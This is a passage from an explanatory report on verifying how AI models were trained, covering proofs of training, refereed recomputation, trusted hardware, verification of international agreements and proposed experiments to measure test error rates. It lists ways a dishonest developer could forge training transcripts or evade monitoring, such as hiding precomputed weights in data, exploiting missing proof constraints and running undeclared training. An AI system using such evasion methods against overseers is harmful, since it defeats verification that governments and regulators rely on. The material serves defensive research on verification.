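Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the third problem the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They cite zkDL, a system for proving the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights, so their statement at one point that nobody has ever proved the gradient calculation for a million weights or more is too broad. No such proof exists yet for a full language model in the processor's own arithmetic.

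The ninth problem affects honest Provers. Processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and by the paper's estimate this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times in a run of this size. If the errors fall in different steps of a 100,000-step run, a Verifier who samples 1,000 steps should expect to find between one and ten of them. An exact repeat of an affected step would not reproduce the faulty result, so the Prover could fail the challenge without having cheated. Completeness guarantees that an honest Prover will be accepted only if the hardware also followed the stated computation.

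### Refereed recomputation

A Verifier can avoid the computational overhead of proofs by having several parties carry out the training and comparing their results. If all the final hashes match, it accepts. If they differ, a referee finds the first step at which the parties disagree and repeats only that step.

Each party keeps a hash of the weights after every training step. The referee first compares the hashes from halfway through the run. If they match, the disagreement started later, and otherwise it had started by then. The referee keeps halving the remaining range in this way until one step is left. For 18,000 steps, this takes at most 15 comparisons, and rerunning the disputed step shows who was wrong.

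This would catch the Prover in the running example. An honest party who trained on the declared web text would get a different hash during the seventh segment, and the referee would find the exact step. Unlike random sampling, the search does not depend on how many steps are false.

The guarantee requires at least one honest party, though the Verifier doesn't need to know which one. If everyone who repeats the training colludes with the Prover, no dispute will arise. The arithmetic must also be reproducible bit for bit. Otherwise, rounding differences will make two honest parties disagree, and the referee will get a third answer.

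Someone also has to repeat the whole run, so the method reduces the referee's work but not the total work. In an "optimistic" version, the Verifier accepts a result unless somebody challenges it. Liang and colleagues point out that this still assumes an outside auditor who can repeat the training. The other parties must also see the data and the weights, which a developer may refuse.

### Trusted hardware

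Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that outside software is not supposed to read or change. The chip can sign a certificate, called an attestation, identifying which program ran there. A program could hash the dataset, train the model and attest to the hash of the final weights. With this method, nobody has to prove each operation or repeat the training.

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip and its keys. Anyone who extracts a signing key can certify computations that never happened, and anyone who can interfere with the isolated area may change the results before the chip signs them. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial trusted hardware. The Verifier must also trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the Verifier is a rival government. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that designing, making and certifying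 chips specially for verification would take six to ten years.

Hardware can also support a cryptographic proof. Akgül and colleagues describe an optional set-up in which the isolated area runs the data-selection software and confirms that nobody has modified that software, while the proof covers the numerical updates. A broken chip would undermine the assurance about data selection but not the proof of the updates.

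*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes two things that such systems might guarantee: that a program ran correctly on its input, and that the input came from a particular source. Even the second guarantee doesn't show that the input is true, just as a certified download from a weather site doesn't prove that it rained.

### What "provable" covers

A sound proof establishes that the stated computation on the committed data produced the committed weights, within any tolerance and sampling limits. In Proof-of-Training-Data, this property is called faithfulness. The 2023 protocol relies mainly on experiments to support it, so a complete and exact proof would be an improvement. Developers usually claim more about their data than faithfulness covers.

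#### The description of the data

A commitment prevents the Prover from changing a dataset later, but it doesn't show that the Prover described the data accurately. The Prover in the running example could include the code collection in its committed data and describe all the data as web text. Every training step would be genuine and the proof would pass. A zero-knowledge proof makes this deception easier, because the Verifier can't look at the documents.

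Tan and colleagues assume that the committed dataset is authentic and say that other work on proofs of training does the same. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, each entry carries a label for its source and licence, and the proof enforces quotas based on these labels. Akgül and colleagues report no quota violations, but an entry with a false label would count towards the wrong quota without causing a violation.

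A proof can include some inspection of the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on randomly chosen entries and proving that it flags less than an agreed share of them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the added code made up about 0.3% of all tokens. If 0.3% of the entries were code, ruling out that share with 95% confidence would take about 1,000 sampled entries with no flags, or about 166,000 using Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound that the paper names. The result would also depend on the classifier recognising the code, and a Prover who knows the classifier could rewrite the code to avoid detection.

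The heuristic tests don't check descriptions either, but in the 2023 protocol the Verifier receives the data and can at least search it for code.

#### Earlier and separate training

The proof covers only training that happens after the Prover commits to the starting weights. The Prover could train on the code collection first, commit to the resulting weights, then train honestly on web text and prove every declared step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proving where the starting weights came from as a future extension. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* starts from a public model but doesn't prove how that model was trained.

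The 2023 protocol addresses this for pretraining with a seed rule that derives the starting weights from the dataset. A zero-knowledge proof could include the same rule as additional constraints. This would also help with uniqueness, which a proof of one training path does not establish by itself.

Neither a proof nor a heuristic test rules out other training runs. The Prover could train a second model in secret and present a perfect transcript for the first. Comparing hashes can show whether a deployed model is the one the proof covers, but finding undeclared runs requires other evidence, such as monitoring of computing hardware.

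#### The implementation

The theorem covers a proof system as designed, and the software may differ from the design. Suppose a programmer leaves the gradient constraint, g = e × x, out of the one-weight example. The Prover can then choose any g. To turn the starting weight of 3 into 60, it sets g to −456, and the update constraint holds because 8 × (60 − 3) = 456. The Verifier would accept this proof every time. Such missing constraints have been found in real systems, and they are hard to notice because honest proofs still pass.

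The theorem may also leave out parts of the physical system. The security analysis by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't cover a network device that someone has tampered with or that cooperates with the Prover. They also decline to give a single cryptographic error bound for the whole system.

Heuristic tests have software errors too, and a faulty calculation could make a false segment look normal. But the tests use several different measurements, so an error in one need not affect the others. A Verifier who relies on a single proof has no such protection unless someone else independently checks the constraints and the software.

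## What verification researchers would use the tests for

A Verifier checks training data to act on the result, for instance by licensing a model, suing its developer or accusing another government of breaking an agreement. How reliable a test must be depends on what the Verifier plans to do and the consequences of an error.

### Uses and the cost of errors

Choi and colleagues define what a successful test would do for each of the six claims in their appendix. They don't say which kind of error would be worse, so the last column below is a judgement based on the likely consequences. The last row adds a use from the literature on international agreements. In the table, n is the number of declared data points, and the Verifier has to choose k and c.

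| Use | What a successful test would do | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a hidden dataset of a forbidden kind | Rule out kn extra points from a different source | A miss, because nobody will look for the dangerous ability |
| Check total training compute | Detect training on more than kn points (k above 1) | A miss, because the model escapes oversight |
| Check that training didn't start from another model's weights | Make it infeasible to build a valid transcript around such a start | A miss, because earlier training stays hidden |
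| Find a backdoor | Let an auditor find it reliably from the data or code | A miss, because an attacker keeps secret access |
| Confirm that safety training took place | Detect training on fewer than cn points (c below 1) | A miss, because the developer gets credit for safeguards that the model lacks |
| Find one copyrighted text | Detect whether the model trained on it | A false attribution, because it accuses an innocent developer |
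| Verify an agreement between rival states | Depends on the agreement | A miss if the violation is large, otherwise a false alarm |

The table covers final verdicts. A first alarm in the 2023 protocol usually doesn't harm anyone's reputation, so a Verifier can make its low-compute tests sensitive and require stronger evidence before it accuses anyone.

A publisher with a copyright claim needs a low rate of false attribution, which a random canary can guarantee, unlike the memorisation tests. The publisher can tolerate misses, since failing to prove one infringement doesn't weaken its case about another.

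A regulator looking for a hidden dataset, by contrast, may need a test that can detect a very small share of the training data. If the concealed code collection makes up 0.3% of the tokens, k is about 0.003, and a test that works only when k is 0.5 would miss it. The regulator would have to set k according to the smallest amount of forbidden data that can give a model the forbidden ability, even if no existing test can detect so little.

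Checking total compute is less demanding because compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. An undeclared 5% of compute rarely matters unless the model is close to a legal threshold.

For safety training, the Verifier also needs to know what training came afterwards, because a developer could do the required training and then remove its effects with undeclared fine-tuning. A complete training history would help an auditor tell whether safeguards were removed or were never strong enough.

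### Demand in 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering firm, builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in this demand. One claim it suggests verifying is that training is following agreed code and data, which is close to what Proof-of-Training-Data would establish. Amodo is also building a pilot system, on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors, that combines recomputation with devices that record network traffic.

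### Repeating segments within a larger system

Several groups of experts have considered how these tests might support an international agreement. Their reports contain informed judgements about the tests but no new trials.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed discussion of retraining. It is a working paper from the US research organisation RAND and had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the literature, looked for ways to defeat each proposed mechanism, and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations.

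They divide the problem into four claims that a Verifier must check:

1. The declared computations really took place.
2. The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. Nobody used the declared computers for substantial undeclared work.
4. There are no large hidden clusters of AI chips.

They then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

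Partial re-execution, the researchers' term for repeating sampled parts of a computation, is in the same layer as physical sensors, and each method covers a gap in the other. A power meter gives some indication of how heavily the chips are being used but can't show what they are computing. Re-execution can test whether the declared training produced the reported checkpoints, but not whether the same chips also did something else.

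The combination also limits forgery, because if the Verifier can account for nearly all of the Prover's computing power, the Prover has little left for constructing a false transcript. Baker and colleagues point out that this makes the problem more like Proof-of-Learning. The unproven assumption that a forgery needs at least as much compute as honest training would then be useful for checking data too.

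However, the system is designed for large violations, which occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. A rule about 90% of a model's training data falls within its scope, but a rule about all of the data may not, because a developer could break it with little computation. The Prover with the concealed code collection could therefore escape detection even if the system worked as intended.

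#### What remains unsolved

Baker and colleagues call the 2023 checks on data order, starting weights and memorisation powerful defences, but note that experimental tests have been limited. They don't know which combination of checks would be enough to rule out false transcripts, and they would prefer a method with theoretical support.

Verification researchers describe one attack that uses the training code itself. The Prover hides precomputed weights in the declared data, then submits "training" code that decodes them and writes them over the old weights. When the Verifier runs this code, it gets exactly the reported checkpoint, so the retraining check passes with zero error. The memorisation tests might catch this, because the hidden weights need not show any memory of the declared data, but nobody designed those tests for malicious code.

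A possible defence is to accept only code with the structure of gradient descent:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here u is a short update rule that uses only the gradients so far, g₁ to gᵢ. The Verifier would run the parts separately and check the gradients with its own code. The Prover could then no longer overwrite the weights directly, and would have to hide the trick in the code that computes the model's predictions or loss. The Verifier would have less code to inspect, but some of it could still be malicious.

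Checking the data for hidden messages is also difficult. The Verifier could look for unusual word frequencies, ask an AI model to inspect samples, or require the Prover to show where randomly chosen documents came from. But honest developers use unusual data too, and someone could plant a message in a public dataset before the Prover collects it. For synthetic data, the Prover could submit the program that generated the text, but the Verifier would have to check that program too. Baker and colleagues class data and code validation as a supplement because it can't establish any of the four claims by itself.

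They conclude that the technical layers will probably remain circumventable until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Chips have a mixed security record, analysts don't yet know how to reconstruct a whole computation from network traffic, and no one has yet built computing clusters that both sides could trust. Security researchers normally assume they can trust someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. In a dispute between states, all of these companies might cooperate with the Prover. As of early 2025, most of the resulting problems had received little or no research.

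Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. That is a reason to continue the research, but weak evidence of security, because the same group identified the attacks and proposed the answers.

### Undeclared training runs

A transcript can't rule out a second model, which the Prover could train secretly on declared computers or in a hidden data centre.

For declared computers, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the time that the chips were active with the time that the declared work should have taken:

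chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose a cluster was active for 10 million chip-hours, and the declared training would take 8 million at 50% utilisation or 10 million at 40%. If the Verifier assumes 50% but an honest Prover achieved only 40%, 2 million chip-hours will seem to be unaccounted for. If the Verifier assumes 40% but a dishonest Prover achieved 50%, the Prover can use 2 million chip-hours for secret training, and the declared training will still seem to account for all 10 million.

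Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation and helping honest developers to reach it. A dishonest Prover might instead exaggerate how much work it did, for instance by submitting code with pointless calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues consider this especially hard to detect.

The formula can't reveal chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. To find those, inspectors would have to follow samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This work is as important as checking transcripts, because a dishonest Prover will choose the violation it is least likely to be caught at. If a Verifier would catch 97% of false transcripts but only half of hidden data centres, a Prover with a choice would build a hidden data centre and have about a 50% chance of being caught.

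### How the expert assessments compare

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rough feasibility estimates by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who reviewed earlier work and consulted experts. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The researchers describe repeating part of a declared computation in a data centre that every party trusts, but call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". They expect most of the mechanisms they studied to need years of development, and think that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology until then. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of that work still recommended re-running a fraction of logged activity on trusted hardware, and warned that indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating.

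Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published to attract corrections, describes a different MIRI proposal. Devices would record the traffic in a data centre and give the Verifier only hashes of it. The Verifier could later choose random records for the Prover to submit to a secure environment for checking.

Cankaya doubts that checking total compute, or how it is split between training and other uses, would stop covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each run of a model on an input. The draft says that such a system should take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that these design requirements can be met. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about recording traffic between individual chips, which they say would require changes to proprietary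 hardware.

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues analyse several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected. The five-year estimate depends on political effort as well as technical progress.

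These researchers all think that verification deserves investment, and none presents partial re-execution as ready to support an agreement between rivals. Their shared view is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups, because Miles Brundage contributed to the RAND and Oxford reports, Aaron Scher contributed to the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for feedback.

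### Deterrence

An imperfect test can still be useful if it discourages cheating. Cankaya takes the condition from cryptographic work on covert adversaries:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If retraining always exposes a false segment, retraining two of 18 segments gives an 11% chance of catching a Prover that falsified one. That should deter a Prover that would lose more than nine times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating. A Prover that takes the same independent risk in ten training runs has a 69% chance of being caught at least once.

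Deterrence depends on the Prover's own estimate of the risk of being caught, and the Prover can practise deceiving the test. Cankaya notes that an attacker could build a copy of the verification system, try out deceptions in private and use only the reliable ones. A published test with a known gap does not deter a lie that fits the gap. Random retraining is less exposed to this kind of practice.

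Deterrence also weakens if the Prover can blame a discrepancy on faulty hardware. If it can explain away half of all detections, the 11% falls to less than 6%, and the penalty must exceed 18 times the gain. But if the Verifier treats every fault as cheating, false alarms could destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to study common causes of false alarms beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating them.

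A regulator may be able to impose a large enough penalty on a company by banning its product. Between rival states, the expected military or economic gain might exceed any penalty the other side could impose.

### Combining imperfect checks

The other argument for imperfect tests is that several together may catch what each would miss. If three independent checks each miss 30% of violations, the chance that all three miss the same one is

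0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. But if they all fail for the same reason, they miss the same violations, and adding the other two checks achieves nothing. The combined miss rate is still 30%.

Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 20% of violations evade all three checks because of a shared weakness, and each check independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each check still misses 30% of violations, but together they miss about 20%, far more than the 2.7% they would miss if their failures were fully independent.

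Two of the 2023 tests, the skipped-data bound and the data-order test, depend on local memorisation, so a model that barely memorises its recent data would weaken both. Retraining measures something different, but it still relies on code and data from the Prover.

Whistleblowers can add a more independent check. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A Prover who can fool a statistical test may be unable to keep so many people quiet. But a small, carefully chosen team might keep the secret, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know.

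More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts, at least one will flag about 14% of them. Requiring all three to agree would reduce false alarms to about 0.01%, but with the 30% miss rates above, the Verifier would miss 66% of violations. A regulator searching for a dangerous dataset might investigate after a single alarm, whereas a court deciding a copyright claim should require more of the checks to agree.

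## Experiments needed before relying on the tests

Those calculations use invented miss rates, because the 2023 experiments did not measure real ones. Measuring them would take far more trials than anyone has run, and researchers would first have to decide what counts as a trial.

### What a clean record permits

Suppose a test catches the violation in all of 20 independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

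(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A test that misses one violation in seven would therefore still look perfect about one time in twenty.

To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the number of trials n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The experimenters need 299 trials without a miss, or 473 if they allow for one miss. They have to fix the number of trials beforehand, because the calculation doesn't hold if they stop whenever the results look good.

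The limit applies only to violations chosen in the same way as those in the trials, whereas a dishonest Prover will choose the violation that the test is worst at catching. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) produced 2,700 honest and false training runs of networks with at most about 500,000 weights. Their Verifier repeated ten segments of each run and looked for odd statistics in the gradients. On the simplest type of network, it missed 4.4% of all the false runs in the main experiment. But it missed 38% when the trainer had skipped the last tenth of the training and made up the records for it, and a Prover who has read the paper can expect this higher rate.

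### What counts as one trial

For a claim about a single training recipe, each independent training run counts as one trial. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of independent model families and training procedures, because twenty runs of one recipe with different random seeds still cover only that recipe.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. A test that works in both could still fail in up to 78% of families (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − √0.05). That limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample of families and researchers pick the ones with public data. Showing with the same confidence that a test fails in fewer than 10% of families would require testing 29 families without a failure.

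Trials that share a model, a dataset or a machine also carry less information than separate ones. A common approximation is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If researchers falsify 50 segments in each of six training runs and ρ is 0.1, their 300 trials are worth about 51. With no misses, the upper limit is then 5.7% instead of 1%. A clean record gives no estimate of ρ, because every result is the same. The experimenters therefore need to include some violations so small that the test sometimes misses them.

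### Seven experiments

The first three experiments mainly measure how the tests behave on honest training. The next three measure deception, and the last checks whether the results hold for a larger model.

| Experiment | Measure | Control | Result that would count against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replication | Memorisation, weight movement and retraining error at each checkpoint | The same data matched to the wrong checkpoints | The effects are absent or much weaker in the same models |
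| 2. Factorial study | Effect of each part of the recipe on those measurements | Repeats with a new seed | A common training method makes honest and false segments look alike |
| 3. Hardware | Share of honest segments and transcripts flagged | Repeats on the original machine | False alarms exceed the stated rate on common hardware |
| 4. Size and placement | Miss rate for each kind of violation | Honest segments under the same checks | The tests miss an amount of data large enough to do harm |
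| 5. Blind trials | Misses and false alarms at fixed thresholds | Honest transcripts mixed in at random | Error rates are clearly higher than in experiments 3 and 4 |
| 6. Adaptive tests | Miss rate for the best attack, on new runs | The same teams attack a check that is known to be broken | One attack works repeatedly within the budget |
| 7. Forecast | Whether the results fall within registered ranges | A forecast of no change from the largest model tested | The signal is weaker than the registered range |

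#### Replication on open runs

An independent group would first repeat Choi and colleagues' 2023 measurements on the same models with its own code, then extend them to the models and checkpoints that study left out. Pythia is the obvious place to start, because its checkpoints and data order are public and the 2023 study covered only three of its eight model sizes.

Matching each segment's data to the wrong checkpoints is a useful control. If the software still reports strong memorisation, it has a bug or is counting easily predicted text as memorised.

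Pythia also provides a test case, because the documentation of its 2.8-billion-weight model appears to contain an error. The replication group could run the 2023 tests on the documented dataset and see whether they flag a problem.

The eight Pythia sizes count as one model family because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order, so they share any peculiarity of that order. Testing OLMo and OPEN-1B would add two more families.

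Most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so a Verifier who retrains from the weights alone will get a different result even from an honest segment. Nguyen and colleagues therefore save this optimiser state at each checkpoint, along with the batch order and the state of any random changes to the data. A public release that lacks these can support the memorisation tests but not the retraining check.

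#### Varying the training recipe

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show why a test works on one and fails on another. A factorial experiment changes the parts of the recipe in a planned pattern. Seven are worth varying in pretraining:

| Part of the recipe | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Active weights | 200 million | 2 billion |
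| Training tokens per active weight | 20 | 100 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon |
| Learning rate after warm-up | Falls throughout | Constant, then falls |
| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Epochs | One | Four, on a quarter of the data |

Testing every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 runs, while a standard fractional design needs 16. This design uses each setting in eight runs and separates the effect of each part from the effects of the others and of any pair. It doesn't always separate the effects of different pairs, so if two parts seem to interact, researchers would need a few extra runs to find out which two. Training each of the 16 combinations twice, with different seeds, would take 32 runs and show how much the measurements vary by chance.

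The design separates the effect of model size from the effect of data per weight, and could show whether Muon weakens the check on weight movement.

Researchers can try the tests on post-training without more pretraining runs. They can put copies of each finished model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then apply the tests to those training segments. For reinforcement learning, the retraining check is the only one of the 2023 tests they could use without redesigning it.

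A factorial study with only one mixture-of-experts design can identify which change weakens a test, but supporting a claim about mixtures of experts in general would require testing models from several developers.

#### False alarms across hardware

For this experiment, researchers would rerun honest segments on other machines, varying the processor generation, the number of processors and the software version. They should set the tolerance on one group of runs and measure false alarms on another.

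Nguyen and colleagues tuned the part of their check that examines gradient statistics to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With a new seed, it rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on their three types of network. Most of the excess came from one atypical reference run for each type. Their Verifier trains its own reference model and compares 60 submitted runs with it, so one unusual reference run causes many related errors.

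Noise can also cause misses. Nguyen and colleagues set the retraining tolerance for their image classifier from honest repeats, and it varied between 0.05 and 0.84 across reference runs. An error of 1 means that the reported end point is wrong by the segment's entire movement. One segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were genuine had an error of 0.58 and passed because the tolerance in that case was 0.65.

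Su and colleagues point out that many retraining checks reduce an interval to the distance between two end points. The experimenters should also record the differences for each layer, so that other researchers can try finer rules on the same runs.

Exact reproduction might make the tolerance unnecessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can simulate a processor's rounding decisions, and so can predict and reproduce differences that look random. The demonstration covers models answering queries, so a hardware study should test the same approach on gradient calculations. If it works, a Verifier could check a segment without owning the Prover's type of processor.

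Long audits also have a multiple-testing problem. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, a Verifier who tests 1,000 honest segments should expect about 10 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If 5 of the 1,000 segments are instead false and the check detects 95% of false segments, the Verifier should expect about 15 alarms, about 10 of them for honest segments.

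To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole transcript at 5%, the false-alarm rate per segment would have to be about 0.005%. Confirming this rate would take roughly 60,000 honest segments without an alarm. It is more practical to retrain the flagged segments, then measure how often the complete procedure rejects an honest transcript.

#### Violations of different sizes in different places

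The 2023 experiments tested each violation at only a few sizes. A Verifier needs to know how the miss rate changes with the amount, location and type of false data.

A reasonable first grid would cover six violation sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the affected data, and five kinds of violation: extra text from the declared source, extra text from another source, random skipping, selective skipping of documents that resemble others, and replacement of declared documents with undeclared ones. The violation could be in one early segment, in one late segment or spread over the run. With 20 trials for each of the 90 combinations, 1,800 false segments would show roughly where the tests are weak.

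The experimenters could then run 300 new trials on each of the ten most important combinations. The trials have to be new because a combination chosen for its poor results may have done poorly partly by chance.

The sizes should also relate to actual harm. Liu and Sharma plot their detection rate against the number of tokens changed and mark the range in which earlier research found poisoning attacks effective. For the concealed code collection, someone would have to measure how much of the code a model must train on before it acquires the forbidden ability.

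Nguyen and colleagues provide a small example of such a curve. Across the three types of network, their full check missed 31–47% of runs with a tenth of the training fabricated, 2–4% with three tenths and none with half. If a share s of the segments is false and the Verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of missing them all is at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

provided that repeating a false segment always exposes it. For ten repeats, this gives 35%, 3% and 0.1%, which is close to most of the results. The formula also gives the number of repeats needed to catch 95% of runs with a tenth fabricated, which is 29.

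Placement can matter more than the total amount. If the trainer falsified only one segment, the ten repeats would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of including it, depending on the length of the run.

#### Blind trials with thresholds fixed in advance

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers who interpreted the measurements also knew which segments were false. In a blind trial, an organiser with no stake in the result would prepare 600 small training runs and put violations in 300 of them, chosen at random. The verification team would submit its software, every threshold and the rule for reaching a verdict before seeing any transcripts. Someone would first have to choose thresholds for the 2023 protocol.

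If the team makes no mistakes, the 95% upper limits on its miss rate and false-alarm rate per transcript would both be just under 1% for this mix of runs. The 300 should include a few honest transcripts with hardware faults, since a real audit would encounter them.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how researchers obtain exact tests of data use by randomising before training, for example by publishing one of two marked copies, chosen at random. The organiser's random choice likewise makes it possible to calculate exactly how likely any score would be if the team were guessing, with no assumptions about how the models behave.

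Some of the planted data could come from *FictionalQA*, whose invented documents the models could hardly reproduce before training on them, so earlier exposure to the same text would be unlikely to confuse the result. But invented documents may be unusually easy to recognise, so the organiser should also plant ordinary text and code.

A blind trial of the training-data tests should have at least two rounds with different recipes, because good results in one round may not carry over to another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US government programme in which several teams submitted detectors for models with hidden triggers, and evaluators ran the detectors from each round on models from other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's did well on the fourth but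 not on the second or third. At least one team's detectors, however, generalised more broadly with each round.

The organiser should publish the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Nguyen and colleagues note that a Verifier who rejected every run in their experiment would still score 0.40 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection rate.

#### Adaptive tests by independent teams

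Proof-of-Learning passed its designers' tests and then failed against attacks designed for it, so outside teams need to attack the 2023 protocol too. Each team would get the full protocol, its code and thresholds, the true transcript and a fixed amount of computing power. Ten times what the honest run used would be reasonable, because the teams need room for failed attempts. The false transcript must still lead to a model that has the forbidden ability. Otherwise, a team could win by hiding data that had no effect.

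The teams could begin with gaps that researchers have already described:

- Skip declared documents and add the same number of undeclared ones.
- Use a lower learning rate than the declared one while training on the hidden data, so that the weights move less.
- Create interpolated checkpoints, then briefly train each one on the declared data to restore the missing memorisation.
- Falsify only part of a segment, so that its error stays below the tolerance.
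- Hide weights in the declared data and submit code that decodes them.

Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an open research problem for this layer of verification. They suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by the US standards institute NIST could attack the proposed systems.

The same teams should also attack the original fixed-tolerance Proof-of-Learning check, which Fang and colleagues have already broken. A team that can't defeat that check probably lacks the skill or time to find a subtler weakness, so its failure to defeat the 2023 protocol would be little evidence that the protocol is secure.

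Designers' own adaptive tests are useful but can't replace independent ones. Liu and Sharma started with a finished model of 100 million weights and tried to alter its behaviour on chosen text without changing the fingerprint of the weights in its public record. They report that their check still detected any meaningful change. The attempt was serious, but Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprint themselves and tried only a narrow set of optimisation methods.

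Once a team has a promising attack, the organiser should run it on models the team hasn't seen. If the attack works again within the budget, the protocol has failed for that kind of violation, even if it has stopped many other attacks.

#### A registered forecast for a larger model

Researchers can't train a frontier model 300 times to measure a miss rate, but they can use the smaller models to predict the test results for a larger one and publish the prediction before seeing those results. The prediction should give a range for each measurement, including the skipped-data bound for honest segments, the share of points above the median and the error between honest repeats.

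Forecasters should make their predictions about a model whose checkpoints they can't already examine. A prediction about the largest Pythia model, for instance, would be less convincing than one about a developer's next training run, because the forecasters could have looked at the Pythia model at any time.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to study the training process, recommends stating hypotheses before running experiments and testing them on several models. It also cites a finding that attempts to identify Pythia's training passages barely beat random guessing, and attributes this to huge datasets, training for close to one epoch and the unclear boundary between used and unused text. A Verifier with successive checkpoints has much more information than those attempts used, but the finding is still a good reason to predict specific measurements rather than just that "memorisation will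 persist".

A prediction with a wide range could easily be correct, so the forecasters should compare theirs with a simple rule, such as assuming the result will match that of the largest model they have tested. If the signal falls below the predicted range, Verifiers shouldn't apply the smaller models' error rates to that kind of model. One correct forecast would support the trend for similar recipes, and a second, for another developer's model, would add much more than further measurements on the first model.

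### Cost and who could do the work

Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on four Nvidia A40 processors. The full programme would need more compute, but still far less than training a single frontier model.

The estimates below use the standard rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token. They assume each processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

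| Experiment | Assumed work | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replication | 1% samples and ten repeated segments for all eight Pythia sizes, and 20 GPT-2 runs | 2,700 |
| 2. Factorial study | 32 runs, plus a tenth for testing and fine-tuning | 18,000 |
| 3. Hardware | 1,000 GPT-2 segments and 100 from Pythia 1B on five kinds of hardware | 6,000 |
| 4. Size and placement | 4,800 false segments, each repeated once, from 300 GPT-2 runs | 4,000 |
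| 5. Blind trials | One round of 600 GPT-2 runs | 3,000 |
| 6. Adaptive tests | Four teams, each with ten times the compute for Pythia 1B | 50,000 |
| 7. Forecast | Sampling one run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size and repeating one segment | 20,000 |

The total is about 104,000 processor-hours, or roughly $310,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, and it could be a few times too low because small models use processors less efficiently. By the same rule, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 6.7 million processor-hours.

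Independent trials are practical for small models. On these assumptions, a GPT-2 run takes about 4.5 processor-hours, so 300 runs would take about 1,400 processor-hours, compared with 375,000 for Pythia 1B. The tightest limits on error rates will therefore come from the smallest models, and the forecast experiment has to relate those limits to the larger models that regulators care about.

The forecast takes little compute if the developer cooperates. For a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, sampling as many passages per segment as in the GPT-2 experiments would take fewer than 500 processor-hours. Repeating one segment of a thousand large batches would take about 19,000 processor-hours, nearly the whole estimate for that experiment.

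#### The AViD workshop

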